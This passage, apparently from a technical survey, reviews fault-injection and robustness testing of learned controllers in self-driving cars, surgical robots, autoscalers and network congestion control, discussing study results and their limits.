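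In some runs with camera faults, the car left its lane and then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to get back. A test that stopped at the lane departure would have missed the collision.

Openpilot alerted the driver before 69.5 per cent of the hazards when the triggers came from the hazard analysis, but before only 46 per cent (757 of 1,634) when the faults started at random times. If the vehicle ahead also braked to a stop, the figure fell to 25 per cent. A single figure for alert coverage is therefore of little use without details of the faults and scenes chosen for the test.

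Only four kinds of alert appeared in the experiments: two for missing radar or camera messages, one for steering at its limit, and one for an imminent collision. A wrong distance in an otherwise normal message triggers neither of the message alerts. It may also prevent the collision warning, which depends on the controller detecting that the car ahead is too close. When messages stopped, openpilot warned the driver and gave up control without slowing the car, so the driver was the only fallback.

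### Perception errors without a cause

Testers can also inject a perception error without specifying its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) call such errors hallucinations and add them to the vehicle positions that perception sends to the controller. Their simulated car must cross a one-way street between five vehicles that have the right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the junction will be clear and adjusts the car's speed to fit the gap.

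They ran 8,695 simulations without hallucinations and 9,661 with them. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. The last column gives approximate collision rates calculated from the published regression.

| Hallucination | What the controller receives | Odds compared with no hallucination | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
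| None | Positions with ordinary sensor noise | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed detection | One real vehicle is absent | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | Vehicles in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees are absent | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 | 2.3% |
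| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100 per cent | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

The order of the list depends on this junction. A 25-degree drift to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while none of the drifts to the left changed them significantly. Hiding or duplicating the first vehicle in the stream multiplied the odds by six, but doing the same to the third reduced them to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the direction and speed of the traffic.

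A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At 54 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one. The controller apparently left gaps large enough to absorb an error of 4.4 metres but often not one of 8.7 metres.

The average collision rate understates the danger of a lasting error. In the runs classed as permanent, the injector decided once, at the start, whether to add a hallucination for the whole run, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent, so only about 18 per cent of these runs contained one. About 4.8 per cent of all the permanent runs ended in a collision. If the runs without a hallucination had the normal collision rate of 1.3 per cent, about one in five of the runs with one ended in a collision.

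The same reasoning casts doubt on another of the study's findings. The smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres without hallucinations and 1.73 metres less in the permanent runs. But even if every hallucination had reduced that distance to zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62, or 1.57 metres. Something else must have shortened the distances, perhaps a change in timing when the injection module was on. Running the module with the probability set to zero would test this.

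The collision results are more credible because the collision rate rose with the amount of injection. At injection probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, it did not differ significantly from normal, and at 50 per cent it reached about 10 per cent.

Testers who inject faults without modeling their cause can use the same method on any perception system, even before engineers have chosen the sensors. But the results don't include a fault rate, so testers can't use them to estimate accidents in service. Engineers also can't tell from the results which part to repair.

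The errors may also be unrealistic. For intermittent hallucinations, the injector makes a new random choice in every control cycle, which lasts 14.5 milliseconds. Even if a vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing in each cycle, the chance that it disappears for the next ten cycles, or 0.145 seconds, is 1 in 1,024, whereas a loose connector might hide it for several seconds. Each run contains only one type of hallucination, but water on a lens could hide one vehicle and shift the apparent position of another.

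The experiment also had no perception network, sensor fusion or tracking, because the positions came from the simulator with some noise added. Its collision rates therefore show how a simple controller handles errors that no earlier component has caught.

### Driving models that explain themselves

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what it is about to do, and outputs a path for the car. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model of this kind, on 1,996 recorded driving sequences. They added noise, fog or a change in brightness to all the camera images and compared the predicted path with the path the car actually took. The error in the table is the average distance between the two paths over 6.4 seconds.

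| Change to the images | Average error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | |
| Mild noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

The average error rose by at most 15 per cent, but many individual paths changed considerably. With severe noise, 71 per cent of paths moved by more than 5 metres on a measure that combines the differences at all 64 points. Five metres on this measure corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. The average error rose much less because a path can move without getting further from the recorded one.

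The path moved by 21.8 metres on the same measure when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, or about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using such changes to detect unreliable paths while the car is driving. But in the experiment they compared each explanation with the one for the undamaged images, which a car in fog does not have. A monitor would need another reference, such as the explanation from a moment earlier, but explanations can also change from one moment to the next for good reasons.

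Some of the link may also come from the model's random sampling of words. Both versions of an image used the same seed, but even a tiny change in the image can still lead to a different word and a different path. Repeating the undamaged images with other seeds would show how often the words and path change without a fault.

The explanation seems to affect the path. When the researchers cut the explanation to a single token, the average error was higher in every condition. Allowing the full text reduced the error by 11.8 per cent on average. A mistake in the text may therefore affect the driving.

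These tests ran on recordings, so the car never followed the predicted path. The results therefore don't show whether, given the next images, the model would have corrected an error or made it worse. Each prediction took 8 to 15 seconds on the data-centre GPU the researchers used, which would make a closed-loop campaign slow. The tests also omitted the failure of a single camera, a frozen image, late frames and bit flips.

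### What protects a car and what defeats it

Frequent recalculation protects a car from brief errors but not from lasting ones. In one cycle of openpilot's main control loop, which runs 100 times a second, an unwanted acceleration of 2 metres per second squared adds only 0.02 metres per second to the car's speed. If the fault lasts 2 seconds, the car gains 4 metres per second, because every new calculation repeats the error.

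In the openpilot study, 9 of 120 injections led to a hazard when radar lost the car ahead only while the dangerous context lasted. When the fault instead started at a random time and lasted until the end of the run, 39 of 120 did. The start times also differed, so duration may not explain the whole difference.

Sensor fusion protects a car from a faulty sensor only if the system can give more weight to a working one. Openpilot relied mainly on radar for the distance to the car ahead, so the camera could not make up for wrong radar readings. When Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the distances from both sensors, 27 per cent of the faults that took effect led to a hazard, and they attribute these hazards mainly to the radar.

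A fusion method that weighs its inputs evenly still fails if they are all wrong in the same way. Dense fog affects every camera on a car, as in the Alpamayo tests, so more cameras would not help. Radar might help, because fog affects it differently. A monitor can also miss a fault if it shares an input with the system it checks, as when a collision warning uses the same wrong distance as the brakes.

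Tracking can bridge short gaps by predicting where an object has moved since the last good frame. It doesn't automatically correct for late data, because positions that all arrive late leave no gap to fill. If each message includes the time of measurement, the tracker can correct for its age. For a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.58 seconds means the tracker must move the vehicle's position forward by 8.7 metres. This correction becomes inaccurate if the vehicle brakes or turns during the delay.

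Smoothing reduces the error from a single wrong value but makes it last longer, and it does not remove a permanent error. To measure how much each protection contributes, testers would have to switch off one protection at a time and inject the same faults again.

An end-to-end driving system has fewer places for such protections. AVFI's network and PilotNet do not output the distance to the car ahead, so a monitor cannot compare it with radar. Designers can still check the input images and the output commands, or run a separate perception system beside the network. They can also check the text Alpamayo produces, but a harmless change of wording is hard to distinguish from a change in the planned action.

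### Comparison with road incidents

Road data suggest that hardware faults should be only part of a campaign. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues cite their earlier study of self-driving tests in California, which attributed up to 36 per cent of disengagements to computer problems and 64 per cent to machine learning. In a disengagement, the automated system stops driving and a person takes over.

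Crash reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration show which roads to include in experiments. Nascimento and colleagues analysed reports from 2021 to 2025 on automated driving and driver assistance. Of the 420 that remained after they excluded stationary cases and those with no alleged injury, 35 per cent came from junctions, 33 per cent from streets and 28 per cent from motorways. The openpilot scenarios, in which one car follows another, therefore cover only some of the situations in which crashes happen. The shares don't show which kind of road is most dangerous, because they don't account for how far the cars drove on each.

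Nascimento and colleagues also list robotaxi incidents from news reports as context for their work. In some, Waymo's cars failed to detect low obstacles such as chains and poles. To reproduce such a case, testers could simulate a car turning into a car park at 5 metres per second with a chain hanging across the entrance. They should first run the scene without injecting a fault, because the perception network may already miss the chain.

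If the network detects the chain, testers can delete it from the list of objects until the car has passed, to see whether another sensor or a monitor would stop the car. This fault model already exists. Kayotee can make a detected object disappear, the openpilot study hid the car ahead from the radar, and Nascimento and colleagues hid vehicles at a junction. None of the published descriptions mentions a scene with a low fixed obstacle in the car's path, so these campaigns would probably not have exposed the problem. A simulator that passes ready-made object positions to the controller can't reveal it either, because it bypasses perception.

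Nascimento and colleagues also mention recalls at Zoox, another robotaxi company, over intermittent tracking errors. A test for these would remove a moving vehicle from the tracker for about a second, then restore it as a new object with no known speed. The scene should include a vehicle that crosses the car's path during the gap. The intermittent faults in their campaign are the most similar to this test, but they would almost never produce a one-second gap because the injector makes a new random choice every 14.5 milliseconds. Choosing the start and length of each gap at random would produce a more realistic fault.

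## Surgical robots

Alemzadeh and colleagues tested RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for keyhole surgery. They started from real incidents, worked out which commands could cause them, and injected faults that would produce those commands. RAVEN II has no learned component, and conventional software turns the surgeon's movements of the hand controls into motor commands. The method also suits learned robots, because a learned policy would send its own commands through similar software, motors and brakes.

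### Incidents during operations

*A Software Framework for Simulation of Safety Hazards in Robotic Surgical Systems*, by Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, draws on 10,624 incident reports about surgical robots that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports include 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. About 88 per cent of the reports involved a malfunction of the robot or its instruments. From 2007 on, injuries and deaths together averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200.

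The robot reported a system error during the operation in 536 cases, and 91 per cent of these errors interrupted the operation. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 43 per cent of the interrupted operations, switched to surgery without it in 61.5 per cent, and rescheduled in 24.8 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some teams restarted the robot several times before switching or rescheduling.

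In one report, two sensors on the robot's joints gave readings that were out of range or disagreed, and the error came back even after an emergency power-off. The team called off the operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic and the first incisions had been made. In other cases no part had failed, but some surgeons let go of the hand controls before lifting their heads from the viewer. The da Vinci, the commercial robot in these reports, stays engaged while the surgeon's head is in the viewer, and in one of these cases an instrument pierced the patient's uterus.

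The reports are more than ten years old and include only incidents that someone chose to report, so they are more useful for choosing which faults to inject than for estimating how often faults occur.

### From three hazards to 45 scenarios

After reviewing almost 1,500 of the reports, Alemzadeh and colleagues defined three hazards:

- The arms or instruments move to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time.
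- They collide with something or come under unintended stress.
- The robot becomes unavailable or stops responding during the operation.

RAVEN II has control software and a separate safety computer that controls the brakes. Each keeps its own record of the robot's state, which can be emergency stop, start-up, pedal up (brakes on) or pedal down (surgeon in control). The software sends the safety computer a regular "watchdog" signal. If a motor command exceeds a safe current, the software stops the signal, and the safety computer puts the robot into emergency stop.

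A hazard analysis (STPA) then produced a list of unsafe commands. One example is a motor command that the software sends while its record of the state differs from the safety computer's. A bad message on the USB link between them could cause this mismatch. To imitate such a message, the researchers overwrote the state that the software received so that it always read "emergency stop". When they did this during start-up, the robot never began to move. When they did it later, the software went into emergency stop and ended the watchdog signal, so the safety computer actually stopped the robot.

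The analysis led to 45 scenarios, which the researchers injected at 25 locations in 13 software functions. They made 2,146 runs in all. The table shows some of the results.

| Injected fault | Runs | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible hand positions in one of every 10, 100 or 500 console messages | 40 | Small jumps, no movement, or an emergency stop |
| Wrong motor position | 10 | Emergency stop |
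| Motor speed sometimes reads zero | 5 | An instrument overshot and hit the floor of the surgical field during start-up |
| Motor command stuck at one value | 1 | Both arms jumped and their cables broke |
| Random value in the commands sent over USB | 5 | The arms jumped and cables broke |
| Safety computer's state sometimes reads "emergency stop" | 10 | Start-up repeated endlessly, or the robot stopped or braked repeatedly |
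| Output to the safety computer stuck at one value | 16 | The robot did not start, or stopped and stayed stopped |

The timing of a fault mattered as much as its kind. The zero speed reading caused a collision during start-up and had no effect afterwards. Faults in the console messages had an effect only after start-up, because the robot doesn't follow the console until then. A campaign that injected every fault in the same phase would have missed some of these hazards.

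Of the 23 scenarios in the console inputs and the control calculations, 6 caused unintended movement, a collision or cable damage. The current check caught 9 and triggered an emergency stop. In 4 the robot hung without potential harm, and 3 had no effect. Another 17 scenarios, all in the communication between software and hardware, left the robot stuck or unresponsive. These figures are only a rough guide, because the outcomes for the first group add up to 22 rather than 23, and two of the six scenarios the paper lists as dangerous are USB link faults, which belong to a different group. But the counts do show that the robot handled wrong calculations better than wrong messages.

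The paper counts the 9 emergency stops as successes, although the third hazard it lists is an unavailable robot. Whether stopping is safe depends on the operation. A restart clears a brief fault, but a loose cable will stop the robot again, and the surgeon then has to remove the instruments and continue by hand.

### Runs without a result and broken cables

Most of the 2,146 runs had no visible effect or an incomplete log. Some of the injected values were within the normal range, and each console message contains only a small increment of movement, so a few plausible but wrong messages hardly move the arm. The incomplete logs came from crashes and hangs, so dividing the number of hazards by 2,146 would not give a meaningful hazard rate. The researchers repeated the scenarios that had a visible effect, using 368 injections in total, and recorded the results by hand.

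Faults chosen to reproduce particular incidents took effect much more often. In preliminary experiments, Alemzadeh and colleagues injected 110 such faults into the real robot, and 96 produced the intended hazard. Most of the other 14 were in the foot-pedal signal, had plausible values or were injected during start-up.

Each broken cable put the robot out of use for almost an hour, so the researchers repeated the most violent faults only a few times. They tested the stuck motor command once. That run showed that the fault can break cables, but at 95 per cent confidence it might do so as rarely as one time in 20. Breaking a simulated cable causes no such delay, so testers can do most repetitions in simulation and confirm a few on the robot. The preliminary experiments included 5,500 injections into a simulated RAVEN II.

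### Four missing safeguards

Alemzadeh and colleagues traced the undetected hazards to four gaps:

- No program monitored the start-up phase, in which the arms find their home positions.
- No program monitored the USB boards, where most of the undetected faults occurred.
- The hardware did not check motor commands. The software did, but a command that changed after this check went straight to the motors.
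- The motor controllers and brakes sent no feedback to the safety computer, so it could not tell whether the brakes had engaged.

The robot's original specification required the safety computer to monitor the motors and brakes, but the version under test did not. A review of the code against the specification could also have found this gap, but the injected faults showed what it could lead to, which makes it easier to decide what to repair first. The paper recommends separate monitors for the USB boards but does not test any.

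### Training surgeons with injected faults

Surgeons training on robots mostly practise surgical skills, whereas pilots also practise handling engine failures in simulators. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2017) builds the RAVEN II injector into a training system. The trainee's hand controls send each movement to both the real robot and a computer model of it. The injector corrupts only the real robot's commands, so the model shows what the robot would have done without the fault. When the real and modelled instrument tips are more than 3 millimetres apart, the hand controls push against the trainee's hand as a warning.

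The injector inserts faults after the software's safety checks so that they are more likely to reach the instrument. In the demonstration, it held the shoulder motor's command constant for 300 milliseconds every 8 seconds. During that time the arm fell behind its intended position. When normal control returned, the software commanded a large correction and the arm jumped. This happened four times. The warning force appeared each time, but the robot stopped itself only at the last jump.

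Li and colleagues report no tests with surgeons or trainees, and say the warning still needs human-factors studies. The jumps last only a few milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to prevent them. An operator may not notice a jump, or may think they caused it. A trainee could learn to recognise the first jump and release the pedal before the next one.

The warning may also come too often. In runs without faults, the model and the robot differed by an average of 2.43 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1.72. If these differences were normally distributed, more than a third would exceed the 3-millimetre threshold. The share was probably lower in the demonstration, because the robot was set to make smaller movements than in some of those runs.

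A proper trial would train one group with faults and another without, then inject a fault at a random moment and measure how long each trainee takes to release the pedal. The timing must be random because trainees would soon learn to anticipate faults that came every 8 seconds.

### Detecting when a learned policy fails

A learned surgical policy is a neural network that turns camera images into instrument movements. Developers usually train it by imitation learning, using recordings of a human operator. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* that such policies are not yet in clinical use. Most research on their failures so far concerns monitors.

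*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained only on successful demonstrations. The monitor takes four successive camera frames and the four commands that follow, then scores how poorly the resulting frame fits what it has learned. The alarm threshold for each task is the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run that resembles those 19 has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the highest score of all 20, so no more than about 5 per cent of successful runs should raise an alarm.

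The researchers tested the monitor on four tasks. Two were simulated, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube), were done on synthetic tissue with a da Vinci Research Kit, the research version of the commercial robot. Of 320 failed runs, 90 were the policy's own failures. The researchers caused the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open, adding a sideways drift to the movement, repeating old camera frames or drawing drops of blood on the image.

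| Result | Camera on the instrument | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| The policy's own failures detected | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Induced failures detected | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| False alarms in 80 successful runs | 2 | 0 |

With both cameras, the monitor missed a larger share of the policy's own failures than of induced failures. A campaign that used only injected faults would have overstated the monitor's detection rate. Induced failures tend to be abrupt, while a policy may fail by lining up an instrument slightly wrong.

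Camera position mattered even more. An operation with only a fixed view could miss more than half of the failures, so a detection rate is of little use without a description of the camera set-up.

Two false alarms in 80 runs are consistent with a true rate from under 1 to almost 9 per cent. Even the observed rate of 2.5 per cent may be too high. If an operation contained 40 such tasks and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at that rate would be about 64 per cent.

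To recognize a frozen camera, the monitor needs the commands as well as the images, because a still image is normal when the instrument is at rest but abnormal when it should be moving. With the instrument's camera, the monitor caught 9 of 10 frozen-camera failures, while a version without the commands caught only 2. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check may be enough for this fault.

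The average delay from the start of a failure to the alarm was 0.98 seconds. It ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the image to 3.44 seconds for a needle in an unfamiliar starting position. At an assumed speed of 10 millimetres per second, an instrument would travel almost a centimetre during the average delay. The researchers measured the delays by replaying recordings, so no alarm stopped a robot. The method also doesn't include a way to recover.

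Without injected faults, the needle policy succeeded in only 10 of 20 runs, while the tissue policy succeeded in all 20. The effects of injected faults would be much easier to study in the tissue task, because the policy is unlikely to fail without them.

### Handing control back to the surgeon

After an alarm, a robot can stop or return control to a surgeon. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose returning control to the surgeon when a policy that inserts a needle becomes uncertain. They train several networks on the same demonstrations, and the robot follows the average of the networks' outputs. The networks mostly agree in familiar situations. When they disagree more than they did in a set of normal runs, the system is supposed to hand control to the surgeon.

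The researchers tested the detector in a simulator by dropping the needle, moving the camera to a poor angle and moving the artificial tissue. When the needle fell at step 8, the detector responded at step 30. They attribute the delay to the gripper and the tissue, which mostly hid the needle from the camera. When they moved the tissue before the needle went in, the networks' outputs often still agreed, because the training data included many tissue positions.

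The experiments didn't test the handover, because the policy kept control after every detection. They also don't give a detection rate. For the needle drop, the researchers applied the detector to the highest disagreement among 12 runs at each step. Step 30 is therefore when the most uncertain run crossed the threshold, and the others may have crossed it later or not at all.

A second safeguard limits the robot's speed near the edge of a permitted region, an ellipsoid around the wound. It calculates

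h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

where x, y and z are the distances of the instrument from the centre along each axis, and a, b and c are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid. The value is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. The controller allows less outward speed as h falls, and none at the edge. Empleo and colleagues tested this separately on a recorded movement, because the simulator could not run the speed controller faster than once a second.

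This safeguard works only if the calculated position of the instrument is accurate. A cable-driven robot calculates that position from sensors at the motors, so slack in the cables introduces errors. If the calculation puts the tip 3 millimetres closer to the centre than it really is, the tip can go 3 millimetres past the edge before the controller stops it.

### Wrong position readings when no surgeon is watching

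In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) measured how large a false position reading has to be before software can detect it. They added errors to recordings of RAVEN II under human control, so the robot never reacted to them. They meant the errors to represent deliberate tampering, but a failing sensor could produce similar ones. They treated 1 millimetre at the instrument tip as the largest acceptable deviation.

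Their detector scores about a quarter of a second of data at a time. For each kind of error, they measured how large the error had to be for a corrupted stretch to score higher than a clean one in 90 per cent of random pairs. A sudden shift had to reach 0.14 millimetres, but a gradual shift had to reach 1.30 millimetres, which is already more than the acceptable deviation.

These figures do not mean that the detector is ready for an operating theatre. It makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 158 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the acceptable number of false alarms in advance, they found no workable threshold for any of the errors in position readings. To show that the detector raises fewer than one false alarm an hour, testers would need at least three hours of clean data without an alarm, and more if false alarms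 cluster.

Slow errors are even harder to detect. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position without any tampering. That would be about 6 millimetres at the tip, by the study's conversion for injected errors. The drift in any quarter of a second was thousands of times too small to detect. A separate hourly check could detect a mismatch of 0.65 millimetres, but it needs an extra sensor on the joint.

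A surgeon who watches the instrument can correct for a false reading without knowing that it exists. A robot that relies on the reading may move the instrument to the wrong place. Suppose the instrument is on target but its reported position is 2 millimetres short. The controller moves it 2 millimetres further, so the reading matches the target but the instrument is past it. Detecting errors quickly also matters more with such a robot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that predicting the motion could give tens of milliseconds of extra warning for a gradual error. A human can't react in that time, but software could apply the brakes.

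Deliberate interference is a separate problem from random faults. In 620 trials on artificial tissue, Jin and colleagues found that small changes to the camera image, designed to make learned policies fail, reduced the policies' success by 61 per cent on average. Random noise that was about as visible barely affected the removal of simulated dead tissue.

### What a full campaign would have to add

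Each of these studies covers part of the problem, but none injects faults throughout an autonomous surgical robot while its policy, monitor and handover are all working.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Closest test among these studies | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Frozen image | Huang and colleagues | Whether the alarm stops the instrument in time |
| Policy network | Flipped bit in a weight | None | Whether the monitor notices |
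| Position reading | Slow drift | Zhang and colleagues, on recordings | How the robot moves in response |
| Motor command | Stuck value | Alemzadeh and colleagues | The same fault with a policy in control |
| Handover | Alarm while the surgeon looks away | None | Time until the surgeon has control |

Testers could start with the tissue task, because its policy succeeded in every run without faults. They would connect the monitor to the brakes and freeze the camera at random moments while the instrument is moving. For each run they would record when the fault began, when the monitor raised the alarm and when the instrument stopped, as well as how far it travelled in between. An independent sensor should measure that distance, since the robot's own readings can drift. Then they would repeat the runs with the monitor off, to see how much harm it prevents, and again with the monitor on and a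 position fault already present, to see whether it still works.

They would also have to decide what counts as a safe stop. Brakes hold the instrument still while the patient's tissue keeps moving with every breath, so braking while the gripper holds tissue could tear it. The campaign should include stops at the worst moments of the task and measure the force on the tissue until someone releases it.

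## Learned controllers in computer systems

Data centres and networks use learned controllers too. A model may decide how many servers to start, which machine runs a job, whether a storage drive accepts a request, or how fast a computer sends packets. These controllers fail in different ways from those in a car or a robot. Users may wait longer than the latency target (the promised response time). Some jobs may never run while others do, which is known as starvation. A controller may oscillate, adding servers and removing them a minute later, or remove so much capacity that the service goes down.

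As in a car, the controller's actions change the data it receives next, but often with a delay. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests a second, each server handles 100, and a controller cuts the number of servers from 12 to 9. The queue grows by 100 requests a second. After 30 seconds, 3,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits more than 3 seconds. If the controller now restores the three servers, the queue needs another 15 seconds to empty. *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) calls this a delayed queueing effect. A test that stops soon after a bad decision can miss most of the harm.

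### A campaign for an autoscaler

An autoscaler adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls. Suppose a team wants to replace an online shop's rule-based autoscaler with a learned one. In this invented example, the training data cover loads of up to 2,000 requests a second. Each server handles 100 requests a second and takes 60 seconds to start. The autoscaler can add or remove servers every 30 seconds. The latency target is 200 milliseconds.

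The team needs a rule-based controller as a baseline, because some faults would hurt any controller. Qiu (2024) notes in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning* that the autoscalers in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services, rely on thresholds for processor use. Gohil and colleagues used a rule of this kind, based on Amazon's recommendations. It raises capacity by 10 per cent when the servers are 60 to 70 per cent busy, and by 30 per cent above that. It cuts capacity by 10 per cent when they are 30 to 40 per cent busy, and by 30 per cent below that.

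The team injects five disturbances:

| Disturbance | How to inject it | Settings to vary | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale metrics | A proxy repeats the last reading | 1 to 15 minutes, starting at low, rising and high load | Keep the current servers and raise an alarm |
| Missing metrics | A proxy drops readings | From 10, 50 or 100 per cent of servers | Do not treat a missing reading as zero load |
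| Load spike outside the training range | A load generator sends 3,000 requests a second | Sudden, or over ten minutes | Add servers at least as fast as the rule does |
| Delayed action | A proxy holds back the command to start servers | 2 or 5 minutes | Do not order the same servers again |
| Dead node | Switch off a machine that hosts several servers | At normal load and during a spike | Replace the lost capacity |

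Stale metrics are dangerous because they hide the effect of the controller's own actions. Suppose 20 servers are 25 per cent busy at night, handling 500 requests a second, when the reading freezes. The rule removes 30 per cent of the servers, receives the same reading, and removes another 30 per cent. The number of servers falls from 20 to 14, 10, 7, 5 and then 4, which can handle only 400 requests a second. The fifth decision comes two minutes after the first. If the reading had frozen at 50 per cent, the rule would have done nothing, so the outcome depends heavily on when the fault starts.

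For the load spike, the team should work out how much harm is unavoidable. Suppose load jumps from 1,000 to 3,000 requests a second while 20 servers are running. No new server is ready for 60 seconds, so 60,000 requests pile up whatever the controller does. If the controller ordered 40 more servers immediately, the queue would be empty after 80 seconds. The rule takes about 157 seconds to empty it. Because the servers stay fully busy until then, the rule keeps ordering more, up to 96, and then has to remove many of them. A learned controller that empties the queue in 100 seconds misses the latency target badly but still does better than the rule.

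The main measures are the share of requests that take over 200 milliseconds, the time to recover after the fault ends, and the server-hours used. The team measures server-hours because a controller could meet the latency target by running 100 servers all day. The team also counts reversals (an increase followed by a decrease within ten minutes) to detect oscillation, and records the longest wait of any request to detect starvation.

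Both controllers handle the same 60 recorded hours of customer requests, once without a fault and once with each disturbance. This takes 720 hours, or three days on ten test clusters. The load generator has to replay the requests rather than recorded metrics, because with recorded metrics the controller's decisions would not affect its later inputs. If a controller has no outages in its 60 runs with a disturbance, its outage rate under that disturbance could still be as high as 5 per cent, so the team may want more runs for the most common disturbances.

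Before the first run, the team writes down which results would block deployment:

- The learned controller causes an outage that the rule avoids under the same load and fault.
- Under any disturbance, its share of late requests could be more than 1 percentage point above the rule's, judging by the upper end of the 95 per cent interval.
- Latency has not returned to normal ten minutes after a fault ends.
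- It saves no server-hours in the runs without faults, which would leave no reason to accept the extra risk.

### Neighbouring controllers and dead machines

A controller that passes this campaign when tested alone may still fail alongside other learned controllers. Qiu trained learned autoscalers separately and then ran them on shared machines. When one autoscaler increased its application's share of the processor, the others' shares shrank without any change in their own actions. In the worst case, 99th-percentile latency was 14 times as high as when the controller ran alone. The last stage of the campaign should therefore include the other controllers that will share its machines in service.

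The location of a fault also matters. Qiu slowed down different parts of a social-network application by making them compete for resources. The average response took 507, 580 or 614 milliseconds depending on which of three parts was affected, and a different chain of calls determined the total each time. In one test, adding a container to a part with lower but more variable latency helped more than adding one to the part with the highest latency.

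Most evidence on dead nodes comes from simulation. *REACH* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned scheduler that places jobs on graphics processors whose private owners may switch them off at any time. With dropouts 16 times as frequent, the learned scheduler still met more than 95 per cent of deadlines, while the performance of conventional schedulers collapsed. But the researchers trained and tested the scheduler in the same simulator, so it may have learned that simulator's pattern of dropouts. A power cut, which removes many machines at once, could be much harder to handle.

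### Congestion controllers under the same attack

A congestion controller decides how much data a computer may send before it receives confirmation that earlier data arrived. Sending too little wastes capacity, and sending too much causes queues to build up in the network. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, and five conventional ones. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program to reduce the share of the available bandwidth that each controller used. The controllers ran as real software on an emulated network.

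In one set of tests, the attacker falsified the minimum round-trip time, which is the shortest time measured between sending a packet and receiving its confirmation. Many controllers treat any longer time as a sign of a queue. If the true minimum is 20 milliseconds and the controller receives 10, it may mistake an empty link for a congested one and slow down. In the other tests, the attacker left the readings correct and varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second.

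An early version of the attacker earned a reward for any harm, and it often made a controller send less, which also shortened the queues. This traded speed for lower delay, which is not clearly worse. Chen and colleagues therefore penalized the attacker whenever the queueing delay fell below its ordinary level. The table shows the results as percentages of the available bandwidth, with losses in percentage points.

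| Controller | Type | Loss with the round-trip time wrong by up to 50% | Use with random bandwidth changes | Use on the worst bandwidth trace | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 2.6 | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Orca | Learned | 7.7 | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| Vegas | Conventional | 10.6 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Illinois | Conventional | Not tested | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| Cubic | Conventional | Not tested | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
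| LP | Conventional | Not tested | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 |
| BBR | Conventional | 14.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The learned controllers lost less than the conventional ones in both kinds of test. When the round-trip time was off by at most 5 per cent, only BBR lost more than a point. The learned controllers made much larger adjustments, not the smoother ones Chen and colleagues had expected. Orca and Canopy apparently did better because they followed changes in bandwidth more closely.

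This is good evidence about Orca and Canopy, but not about learned controllers in general. Canopy's training used formal verification to make it robust. LP is meant for background transfers and slows down at the first sign of a queue, so part of its loss is by design. The ranking also depends on the measure. Under random bandwidth changes, Canopy's average queueing delay was 17 milliseconds, compared with 2 for Vegas, and a video caller might care more about delay than bandwidth.

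The attacker probably didn't find the worst cases either. For four of the six controllers in the bandwidth tests, the most damaging trace had been developed against a different controller.

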